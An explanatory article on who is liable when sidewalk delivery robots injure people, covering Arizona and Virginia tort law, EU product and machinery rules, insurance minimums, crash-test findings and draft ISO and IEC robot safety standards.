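In Arizona, the duty is probably the easiest part to establish. A delivery robot must yield to pedestrians and may not unreasonably interfere with them, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 28-1224 — Operation requirements* (2026). Courts often treat breaking a safety rule like this as negligence in itself, which explains why Perez's lawyers allege that the robot failed to yield.

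Causation could be harder to prove, because many people have back trouble at 73 and the police officer recorded only a cut. Medical scans from before and after the fall may matter as much as the robot's data.

A jury can also struggle to decide what reasonable care means for software. Jurors know how a careful driver reverses, but few could say how much testing a robot needs before it reverses among pedestrians. A claimant can partly avoid this problem by pointing to a simpler failure. Perez's lawyers could ask why the robot moved after knocking her down. If it did reverse towards her a second time, that may be the strongest part of her negligence claim, because Starship could have programmed its robots to stay still after any contact.

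Shannon would have to prove the same things against Avride. His claim against Uber is less straightforward because Uber's app took the order but Avride's robot made the trip. In Arizona, a company does not become a robot's operator merely by dispatching it. A claimant there would need to prove some other fault by the app company, such as choosing a delivery firm it knew was unsafe.

### When a remote supervisor makes the mistake

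An employer is generally liable for harm its employees negligently cause while doing their jobs. To use this rule, a claimant must prove that a particular worker was careless, that the worker was the company's employee or agent, and that the mistake happened in the course of the work. The claimant does not need to show that the company's managers did anything wrong.

Perez's complaint alleges that the supervisor either failed to intervene as Perez walked nearby or steered the robot backwards into her. The second would be much easier to prove from a log, because a steering command leaves a timestamped record. Failing to intervene is a mistake only if the supervisor was supposed to be watching.

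Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* requires a human agent who "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over the robot. This is looser than the active monitoring that press accounts of the case suggest Arizona requires. Starship could argue that a supervisor who could have watched the video but was busy with another robot met the statute's requirement. The law would protect pedestrians better if it specified when someone must be watching, such as whenever a robot reverses near people.

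The same statute makes the company the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law. The police can therefore hold the company responsible for a traffic violation without identifying the supervisor, but an injured person must still prove her claim for damages under the general law. If an agent of the company, such as the supervisor, controls the robot outside the scope of the job, the agent becomes the operator instead. This would probably apply to a supervisor who used the robot to chase a pedestrian for fun, and the victim might then have a claim against someone who cannot pay.

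Companies are also usually not liable for the negligence of independent contractors, and Serve buys some of its remote piloting from other firms. Someone injured by one of its robots might therefore have to show that Serve controlled the pilots' work closely enough to be responsible for them, or that Serve itself was negligent, perhaps by giving each pilot too many robots. A legislature could remove this difficulty by making the operator liable for the actions of anyone who steers its robots, whoever employs them.

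### Proving that the robot was defective

Strict product liability lets an injured person recover damages without showing that the manufacturer was careless. Perez would still have to prove that the robot was defective, and on July 7, 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court made clear that proving a defect is not enough on its own.

In *Maywald v. Toyota*, a driver fell asleep in a Toyota 4Runner, crossed the centre line and hit a car carrying Shawn and Tanya Maywald. The Maywalds argued that the 4Runner was defective because it had no lane departure warning. Justice Beene (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that a claimant must separately prove that the product was defective, that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is unsafe in normal use. The 4Runner was not defective, because normal use includes a driver who stays awake.

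A defect makes a product unreasonably dangerous if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If consumers have too little experience with a product to know how safe it should be, which is probably still true of delivery robots, a court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. It can consider how useful the product is, how likely and serious an injury would be, how obvious the danger is, and whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product much worse or too expensive. The Arizona Supreme Court (2026) explained in its news release that courts should examine the product as the company designed and sold it, rather than simply compare it with one that has more safety features.

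This ruling both helps and hurts Perez. She cannot win just by showing that a better rear sensor or a reversing alarm would have prevented her fall. But Toyota won largely because a human driver was responsible for steering. A delivery robot has to avoid people itself, so one that backs into a pedestrian has arguably failed in normal use. The ruling is also encouraging for bystanders, because the court did not reject the Maywalds' claim on the ground that they were in a different car and had not bought the 4Runner.

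In a case about faulty manufacture, the defect must have existed when the product left the defendant's control, according to JSH's *Products Liability* (2025), a guide by an Arizona law firm. A car leaves Toyota's control when the company sells it, but Starship's robot never left Starship's control, because the company built it, kept it, updated its software and sent it out to deliver food. Starship could argue that it sells deliveries, not robots, so product liability does not apply to it. A court might well reject this, since the company would be escaping a manufacturer's liability by keeping more control over its product than most manufacturers do. But until a court does so, a claimant would be unwise to drop her negligence claim.

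JSH also notes that inadequate warnings can make a product defective. If the robot sounded no alarm, this gives Perez a more promising way to use that fact, because she could argue that Starship failed to warn of a danger it should have anticipated.

### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses some of these problems. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985, so the Tallinn passengers almost certainly can't use the new directive.

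The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in updates that they control. It also applies when a company first puts a product to commercial use without selling it. A company that builds robots for its own fleet therefore could not escape liability by arguing that it never sold them, as Starship might in Arizona.

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the damage. If a robot enters a road on red because it has misread the signal, that would seem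 to be such a malfunction. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

These rules apply mainly to manufacturers. If a restaurant chain bought robots and ran them carelessly, an injured person would have to claim against the chain under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Britain is outside the EU and not bound by the new directive, so a pedestrian injured in Leeds does not benefit from its presumptions.

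### Who holds the logs and the video

The operator holds most of the evidence for every type of claim.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Records that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the company | A failure to take reasonable care that caused the injury | Earlier incidents, test results, number of robots per supervisor |
| Employer's liability for a supervisor | A careless act or omission by its worker, in the course of the job | Steering commands with times, the supervisor's video feed |
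| Defective product (Arizona) | A defect that made the robot unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | Sensor data, software version, the robot's video |

Video alone often doesn't establish the cause of an injury. It could show Perez's robot reversing, but only the command log would show whether software or a person made it reverse. The sensor data would show whether the robot had detected her. If it had, the fault is probably in how the software controls the robot's movements. If it hadn't, the fault is probably in how the robot detects people behind it.

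To its credit, Starship gave the campus police its video. But universities have told their police to contact Starship first after an incident so that the company can "lead" the investigation, according to a 404 Media article in the AI Incident Database. The company's technicians may understand a robot's data better than the police do, but they work for the party that might have to pay. In Pittsburgh, Starship disputed Emily Ackerman's account of being blocked, based on its own reading of a video. Its statement about the telemetry in Tallinn is also a summary by an interested party.

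Evidence from other sources can limit that advantage. TLT published video of the Tallinn collision on social media, according to Sitel, a Macedonian television channel. Such footage could show how long the driver had to react. In Jersey City, Ahern's photographs helped link the collision to a particular company's robot. Arizona makes identification easier by requiring each robot to display its owner's name, contact details and a unique number, according to Justia's *§ 28-1226* (2023), although someone who has just suffered a concussion may be unable to write them down.

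In the United States, a lawyer can write to a company soon after an injury and ask it to preserve its data, and courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence it should have kept. A claimant can demand the company's records once she has sued, but that is too late for someone who needs to see the video to decide whether to sue. A permit that entitles injured people to a copy of the footage should therefore also entitle them to the command log and require the company to provide both within a few weeks.

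The company operating a campus's robots can also change. Avride is taking over 21 American campuses that Starship used to serve, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). If a Starship robot injured a student on one of those campuses last spring, Starship would still hold the records after Avride replaced it. Universities should specify in their contracts how long a departing operator must keep its incident data.

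### Shared fault in Arizona and Virginia

Starship says Perez was negligent herself. The effect of this defence depends on the state. Suppose a jury values a claimant's losses at $100,000 and finds her 20% at fault, perhaps because she walked close behind a robot while looking at her phone.

Arizona uses comparative negligence. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-2505. Comparative negligence; definition*, a claimant's carelessness does not bar her claim, but it reduces the damages in proportion to her share of the fault:

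award = damages × (1 − claimant's share of fault) = $100,000 × (1 − 0.20) = $80,000

A claimant in Arizona can recover some damages even if she is 99% at fault, according to FindLaw. If she wins on strict product liability, she could recover the full $100,000, because contributory negligence is no defence to such a claim under the Arizona Legislature's *12-2509. Scope of contribution and comparative negligence*. The statute does allow a defence of assumption of risk, which applies to someone who knew about a danger and chose to face it. That would be difficult to prove against a person who walked behind a robot that had just passed her.

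Virginia keeps the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a claimant whose own carelessness, however slight, contributed to her injury generally recovers nothing for negligence. Virginia also does not recognise strict product liability as a separate claim, although an injured person may be able to sue for breach of warranty.

| Rule applied to $100,000 in losses | Claimant recovers |
|---|---|
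| Arizona, negligence, claimant 20% at fault | $80,000 |
| Arizona, strict product liability, same carelessness | $100,000 |
| Arizona, negligence, claimant 20% and a third party 30% at fault | $50,000 from the operator |
| Virginia, negligence, claimant 20% at fault | $0 |

The third row shows why Starship's reference to a third party matters. According to FindLaw, each defendant in Arizona pays only for its own percentage of the fault. If a jury assigned the university 30% of the fault for how it laid out the garage entrance, Perez could recover that $30,000 only from the university. Starship could not reduce its share by blaming its own employee.

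Avride's robots now deliver in Arlington, Virginia, and the state's rule seems especially harsh for bystanders because almost anyone who collides with a sidewalk robot could have looked more carefully. Many pedestrians in the Arizona campus study took no action to avoid a robot. A lawyer could call that carelessness, even though pedestrians have no reason to expect that they must watch for machines on the sidewalk. Neighbouring Washington, D.C., relaxed the same rule in 2016 for pedestrians and cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles. Virginia could do the same for people hit by delivery robots without changing the rest of its injury law.

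### What insurance has to cover

A claim is worth little if the operator cannot pay. Arizona Legislature's *28-1228. Insurance* requires a company that runs delivery robots to carry at least $100,000 in general liability cover. Carey's column wrongly gives the figure as $10,000.

Arizona's $100,000 minimum for delivery robots is higher than its minimum for cars. A driver needs $25,000 of cover for one injured person, $50,000 for two or more and $15,000 for property, according to the law firm JSH (2025). A delivery robot is far less dangerous than a car, so the robot minimum is not obviously too low. But a spinal fracture can easily cost more than $100,000 in the United States once lost wages and long-term care are included. If an accident like the one in Tallinn happened in Arizona and the policy paid no more than the minimum, nine injured passengers would get about $11,000 each.

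The minimum insurance sum matters when a small start-up fails after an accident. It makes little difference for a large operator such as Starship, which can buy more cover or pay from its own funds. Legislatures could set a separate, higher limit for accidents with several victims, as car insurance law does, and adjust it for inflation. San Francisco and Britain still set no minimum sum.

An insurer pays when its customer is liable or when settling costs less than fighting the claim. A claimant who can't prove fault or a defect may therefore get nothing, even from a fully insured company.

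### Strict liability or fault

A legislature could make operators strictly liable for injuries that their robots cause. A claimant would then have to prove only that the robot caused her injury and how much she had lost. Perez would still have to prove that the fall broke her spine, but she could skip the arguments about the supervisor, the software and whether a robot that never left Starship's control counts as a product.

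Strict liability suits delivery robots better than it would suit most businesses. A bystander gets nothing from the trip and cannot inspect the machine, while the operator holds the data and decides how many trips to make. The number of trips matters because, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing under a negligence rule for the accidents that still happen. It therefore has no reason to count them when it decides whether to send out another 50 robots, whereas strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for them.

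Strict liability should not cost an operator much if its robots are as safe as it claims. If they caused one $100,000 injury in every million deliveries, the rule would add at most ten cents to each delivery. At one injury in 50,000 deliveries, it would add up to two dollars. That might make some routes unprofitable, but robots on those routes would be injuring people fairly often. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which example is closer to reality.

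Operators can fairly object that a human courier on a bicycle would be liable only for negligence. Strict liability for robots alone could push deliveries back to couriers, or to cars, which hurt people more seriously, though that effect would probably be small at ten cents a delivery. Courts can also question a cyclist about what he saw and did, whereas a claimant against a robot company needs experts to interpret its logs. Some countries, including Germany, already hold the keepers of motor vehicles liable without fault. But Germany has traditionally exempted vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres per hour, which would exempt most delivery robots.

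Strict liability also doesn't have to cover every injury near a robot. The Arizona court kept its two-part test to stop strict liability from becoming what it calls absolute liability, under which a maker pays whenever its product hurts someone. A statute for robots could reduce damages for the claimant's own carelessness, as Arizona does in negligence cases, and deny them to people hurt while kicking or riding a robot. Because robots record so much, false claims should be easier to expose than in most traffic accidents.

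Liability is hardest to assign when the robot is stationary. The man in Chicago who needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot was hurrying to catch a bus. Making operators pay automatically for every fall over a parked robot would treat them more severely than the owners of benches or badly placed bins. But a robot stopped across a curb ramp differs from a bench because people cannot learn where it will be. A fair compromise would be strict liability when a moving robot hits someone or forces a vehicle to brake, and a presumption of fault when someone falls over a stopped one. The operator could rebut that presumption by producing the log and showing that the robot had stopped in a sensible place, for a good reason and for no longer than necessary.

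## Crash tests and design standards

Whoever pays for an injury, how bad it is depends partly on how the company built and programmed its robot. The energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 55-pound robot moving at 5 mph, such as one of Avride's in Jersey City, carries about 62 joules of kinetic energy. A 550-pound robot moving at 12 mph, the maximum weight and speed Pennsylvania allows on a sidewalk, carries about 3,590 joules, nearly 58 times as much. The extra weight multiplies the energy by 10, and the extra speed multiplies it by almost 6.

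Energy alone is a poor guide to injury, though. A 14-pound bowling ball dropped from one metre also lands with about 62 joules, which can break a toe but won't damage a mattress. Injury depends on which part of the body the robot hits, how hard its surface is and how suddenly the person's body changes speed. A heavy robot also keeps rolling after the impact, so much of its energy never reaches the person.

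Engineers allow for this by combining the two masses into one effective mass:

m = 1 ÷ (1/m of the robot + 1/m of the head)

When a robot hits a small child's 2.7-kilogram head, the effective mass is 2.44 kilograms for a 25-kilogram robot and 2.67 kilograms for a 250-kilogram robot. Making the robot ten times heavier raises the effective mass by only about 10%. The formula ignores the neck and the rest of the body. It also doesn't apply when a robot rolls over a foot or pins someone against a wall, where its whole weight can matter.

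### Tests with crash dummies

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a robot into dummies at a car crash-testing centre in Biel, Switzerland. Their robot, Qolo, carries people with lower-body disabilities. It weighed 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger and 60 kilograms empty. The researchers used the empty robot to represent a delivery or cleaning robot. It struck the dummies with a flat nylon plate on its front, set at the height of the body part they wanted to hit.

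The child dummy weighed 15 kilograms and represented a child aged three to five. The adult dummy represented an average American man. The team ran 14 tests with the child dummy and five with the adult dummy, at about 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second (2.2, 3.3 and 6.9 mph).

| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg robot: serious injury | Very low | Very low | 14% |
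| Child's chest, 60 kg robot: serious injury | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg robot: serious injury | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% |
| Adult's shin, 133 kg robot: fracture | 8% | 15% | 33% |

In European car tests, a 20% chance of serious injury is unacceptable. At the highest speed, the chance of serious chest injury was well above that, even with the lighter robot.

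Most of the child's risk appeared somewhere between 1.5 and 3.1 metres per second. Weight mattered less than speed, but in the chest tests it still had an effect. The heavier robot produced almost the same peak force as the lighter one but compressed the chest by 27.6 millimetres instead of 23.4, which raised the estimated risk by half. The researchers' finding that mass hardly matters above 20 kilograms comes from a simulation of blows to the head, so it isn't a good reason for a legislature to drop weight limits.

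The shin figures look too high. An adult who walks into a heavy, stationary object at normal walking pace also hits it at about 1.5 metres per second, and far fewer than 15 in 100 such people break a leg. A living person's leg can yield in a way a dummy's probably cannot. But Paez-Granados and Billard note that women and people over 70 break bones more easily than the average man the dummy represented.

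The falls are more worrying because slowing the robot does less to make them safe, since the height of the fall and the hardness of the concrete stay the same. Half of the child trials, and one of the three in which the adult dummy fell, ended in a blow to the head that would probably have caused serious injury. The tests show why a slow bump can be serious for an older person, but not how often a real collision would knock someone over, because a dummy cannot put out a hand or recover its balance. According to her lawyers, Trudy Perez was injured in a fall of this kind in Tempe.

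As far as can be found, nobody has published the same tests with the robots now on sidewalks, or newer tests with a comparable range of dummies. Even empty, the Swiss robot weighed more than twice as much as Starship's. The plate struck the child dummy's head 84 centimetres above the ground, while the body of Starship's museum robot is only 57 centimetres high. The Starship robot would be more likely to hit a standing child of that size in the chest or legs, though a five-foot patrol robot could reach the head.

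A city could fill this gap by asking every operator for a crash test of its robot at top speed, with child and adult dummies. Even a few impacts would show whether the robot has a hard edge at the height of a child's face.

### Speed and stopping distance

A speed limit caps the robot's own speed, but injury depends on how fast the robot and the person meet. If a robot moving at 5 mph (2.2 m/s) and a child walking at 1.1 m/s were heading towards each other, they would collide at 3.3 m/s, slightly faster than anything in the Swiss tests. To keep the impact below 1.5 m/s, the robot would have to slow to 0.4 m/s (less than 1 mph). No city will set a general limit that low, so the robot has to brake before it touches anyone.

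The distance it needs is the distance it travels before the brakes act, plus the braking distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The table uses illustrative values of half a second for the delay and 3 metres per second squared for the deceleration.

| Speed | Example | Energy of a 55-pound robot | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
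| 3 mph | San Francisco's limit | 22 joules | 1.0 metre |
| 5 mph | Avride in Jersey City | 62 joules | 2.0 metres |
| 7 mph | Coral Gables' limit | 122 joules | 3.2 metres |
| 11 mph | Top speed of Serve's newest model | 302 joules | 6.5 metres |

A person can step out of a shop doorway well within two metres of a passing robot. However good its sensors were, a robot travelling at 5 mph would still be moving when it reached her. The practical answer is to keep the robot slow enough to stop within the clear space it can see ahead, and to have it treat doorways and corners as if someone were about to come out of them.

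Wet leaves or ice lengthen a robot's stopping distance. If the grip halves, a robot travelling at 5 mph needs about 2.8 metres to stop. Operators should therefore test stopping distances in the worst weather their robots will work in.

*Pedestrian* (2025), a conference paper on a field test with a robot in a city, found that slow robots caused congestion while fast ones caused more psychological stress. These findings support having robots move at walking pace on empty stretches and slow well before they reach people, and keeping them off streets so crowded that they would have to crawl. Braking late and hard can also be dangerous, as Mark Chaney's collision in West Hollywood showed.

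Softer covers would help when braking fails. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulation, a rubber surface cut the peak acceleration of a child's head by up to 82% compared with nylon, while a carbon-fibre surface increased the level of injury by 15%. They had checked the model against real impacts with nylon only, so the exact reduction is uncertain. Padding is cheap and, unlike software, still works when the sensors have missed someone, though it does little to protect them in the fall that follows.

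### What the standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards written by expert committees. Its 2014 standard for robots that work near people, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. A robotics committee has since rewritten it for service robots in general. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers collisions, noise, braking, batteries, data privacy and how people become aware of a robot. ISO registered a final version for approval in July 2025 but had not yet approved it in mid-2026.

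The draft leaves out most of the robots that bystanders meet on a sidewalk. It does not cover cargo robots that fall under a separate standard, and it sets no requirements for operating in road traffic. It also excludes robots for "military or public force" use, so it would probably cover a K5 patrolling a mall for a private landlord but probably not the same model leased by the police. Robots built before the standard's publication are also exempt.

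Another body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has drafted a standard for delivery robots, which its committee on electric transporters circulated for a vote in early 2025. The draft, IEC's *E-transporters* (2025), covers machines that carry goods with no driver aboard, including those steered remotely. Most of these machines travel below 6 kilometres per hour, but some exceed 30.

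The IEC draft addresses many of the failures in earlier cases. It has sections on braking distances, emergency stops, object detection, lights, warning sounds, and guards that keep wheels off people's feet. Such guards might have spared the toddler at the Stanford mall. The draft also sorts collisions into injury levels by the robot's speed and total mass. This is better than a weight limit alone, provided it doesn't let light robots go much faster, because the head-impact simulation suggests that a light robot can be nearly as dangerous as a heavy one at the same speed. The draft's contents list braking on dry surfaces but not on wet ones.

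*E-Transporters*, the IEC project's entry in a Serbian standards catalogue, shows that the committee approved the draft for its final stage in May 2025, but the standard was still unpublished in the spring of 2026. The IEC does not certify products itself. The standard will be a recommendation, which manufacturers will not have to follow unless a law, a permit or a customer's contract requires it.

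Unlike those two standards, which are about the machine, the ISO 4448 series is about how robots should behave in public. The Urban Robotics Foundation, which started and leads the series, had aimed to complete it in 2025. So far the main result is an overview, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024), which sets no requirements. It defines a bystander as someone near a robot who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained, a reminder that designers cannot count on people to look out for their machines.

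The overview also introduces "shy distance", the minimum gap that a robot must try to keep from bystanders. The local authority would set it and could require multiples of it in different situations. A robot following a person might have to stay three shy distances back but could pass another robot at half the shy distance. This would give cities something to measure, which a bare duty to yield does not. It would also show which routes are too narrow. On a 48-inch sidewalk, a robot as wide as Starship's and a pedestrian half a metre wide would have at most 15 centimetres between them when side by side.

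The rest of the series is far from ready. ISO closed comments on a working draft of Part 2, about operating concepts, in November 2025 and registered Part 3, about planning ahead on a route, only in May 2026. A city council would most need Part 7, on how robots should behave around pedestrians. ISO received a proposal for that part in May 2024 but has published nothing yet. Price is another obstacle for residents, since ISO charges 135 Swiss francs for the 24-page overview.

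The project's leader has questioned whether robots should always give way. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) calls that default inadequate and gives the example of an automated wheelchair carrying a passenger through an airport. The example is a good one because the passenger has as much right to pass as anyone else, but it doesn't support an exception for a robot delivering food. A rule could give priority to people, whether they are walking or riding in a machine.

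### The European machinery regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, unlike the standards, is binding law. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted it in 2023, and it applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it sets health and safety requirements for manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and also applies in Northern Ireland. It does not apply in the rest of the United Kingdom.

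Delivery robots most likely count as machinery under the EU's machinery regulation, because they are powered machines that fall outside the EU's approval rules for cars. The regulation's requirements for machines that move by themselves include detecting people nearby and allowing a human supervisor to stop them remotely.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can still assess lower-risk machines themselves, and that machines that reach the market before January 20 remain under the old directive. A company could therefore run an older fleet in Tallinn for years without meeting the new rules. An outside laboratory would be a better judge of whether a robot stops for a child than the company that wants to sell it, so a city might reasonably ask for an independent test even where EU law accepts self-assessment.

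A voluntary standard gains some legal force when the EU lists it in its Official Journal, because authorities then presume that a machine built to it meets the matching legal requirements. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a catalogue entry for the draft service robot standard, links the draft to both the old directive and the new regulation. Manufacturers can prove safety in other ways, but following a listed standard is usually easier, so the delay in finishing the standards matters even though nobody has to follow them.

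In July 2026 the EU also changed how its AI Act applies to machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves machinery to a different part of the act's list of products. Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains that the act's technical duties for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery, so a manufacturer should not need a second assessment. Bystanders therefore depend on the machinery rules to cover mistakes in image recognition, such as a missed pedestrian or a misread signal.

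The United States appears to have no equivalent for sidewalk robots. According to The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026), a report from four organisations, including the federal standards agency NIST, describes rules that vary by city and responsibilities that are often unclear. A city without its own engineers could write tests from the IEC draft into its permits once the draft is final.

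### Sound, lights and shape

A bystander who notices a robot early can avoid it, but most ways of making a robot noticeable have drawbacks. Researchers interviewed blind people, who wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. The EU and the United States already require electric cars to make an artificial sound at low speed. But people who live on a delivery route would hear the robots all day, and ten robots making the same sound are together ten decibels louder than one, which most people hear as about twice as loud.

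The standards have not resolved this conflict. The ISO draft treats noise as a hazard but also requires designers to consider how people become aware of a robot. The IEC draft links the level of the warning sound to the robot's speed, which makes sense because a faster robot gives people less time to react. A sensible addition would be to raise the volume only when someone is within a few metres and to adjust it to street noise.

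Lights and reflectors help drivers see a robot on a crossing at night, and they annoy people less than noise does. They are less useful for telling pedestrians what the robot is doing. If one company's flashing light means its robot is turning and another's means it is stuck, pedestrians will learn to ignore both. The ISO overview proposes common signals using sound, light, touch and movement, but nobody has agreed on them yet.

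A low robot is less likely to strike a child's head, but people looking straight ahead may fall over it. A tall one is easier to see, but Paez-Granados and Billard warn that it could hit a pregnant woman's abdomen. For a person with a white cane, the robot's lower edge matters more than its top. American accessibility standards treat an object as detectable by cane if its lowest edge is no more than 27 inches above the ground. A robot with a solid body close to the ground easily meets this standard, but an open lid or overhanging tray might not.

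Flags are the usual way to make low robots easier to see. They raise the height of Avride's robots to more than four feet, according to NJDOT BPRC, and of Starship's museum robot to 119 centimetres. That is about eye level for many wheelchair users and for a child of six or seven. A man in Chicago hit his eyelid on a robot's flag. There is no published evidence on how many tripping accidents flags prevent, but a pole that bends easily and has a soft, rounded tip should keep most of the benefit and remove most of the danger.

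### Identification and stop controls

A bystander needs to know whom to call and often has only seconds to find out. Arizona and Japan already require robots to display identifying numbers. A printed number works better than a code like the codes on the lids of Pittsburgh's robots, because people can read it from a distance, remember it or photograph it as the robot drives off.

Sign makers often allow an inch of letter height for every ten feet of viewing distance. At that ratio, a robot's identification number would need characters about four centimetres tall to be legible from five metres. Characters that size fit on any delivery robot. The number should appear on all four sides, along with a telephone number that a person answers whenever the fleet is running. In Huntington Park, a company installed an emergency button on a patrol robot, but nobody arranged a useful response.

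Both draft standards include emergency stops. A large button would help someone whose coat has caught in a wheel, but it would also let children or vandals stop every robot that passed. That risk seems acceptable if the robot notifies its supervisor and can restart after a few seconds' check, though a robot stopped in the wrong place would block the path. Some wheelchair users also find low buttons difficult to reach, so people should be able to stop the robot by phone or voice command too.

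When a robot blocks someone's path, that person needs a way to make it move. The ISO draft has a section on moving a robot in an emergency, and the IEC draft includes an "emergency evacuation mode". A permit could require a "move aside" control that makes the robot back away slowly along the route it came by, if its rear sensors detect nobody behind it.

### Robots that get stuck

The easiest way to prevent robots from getting stuck is to keep them out of places they cannot leave. The ISO overview distinguishes planning a whole trip from choosing the next movement, and proposes a middle range in which the robot looks for barriers well ahead. A robot that could see far enough would notice scaffolding across the far end of a narrow sidewalk and wait at the corner. ISO has barely begun Part 3, which covers this middle range.

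The overview also proposes a journey data recorder, which would log whether the robot kept its shy distance and help investigators reconstruct a crash. Cities could use the same log to compare designs by how many minutes each blocks the sidewalk.

Some robots will still break down, and a brake that locks when the power fails keeps them from rolling into the road. But the same brake can stop a passer-by from pushing a robot off a curb ramp. Dragging a 25-kilogram robot with locked wheels over dry concrete takes roughly 170 newtons, about the force needed to lift 17 kilograms. A 180-kilogram patrol robot would take more than 1,200 newtons, which is too much for most people. A brake release that anyone could find would make a robot easier to move, but also easier to steal. Releasing the brake on a heavy robot on a slope would be dangerous, so the operator should have to send someone quickly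 instead.
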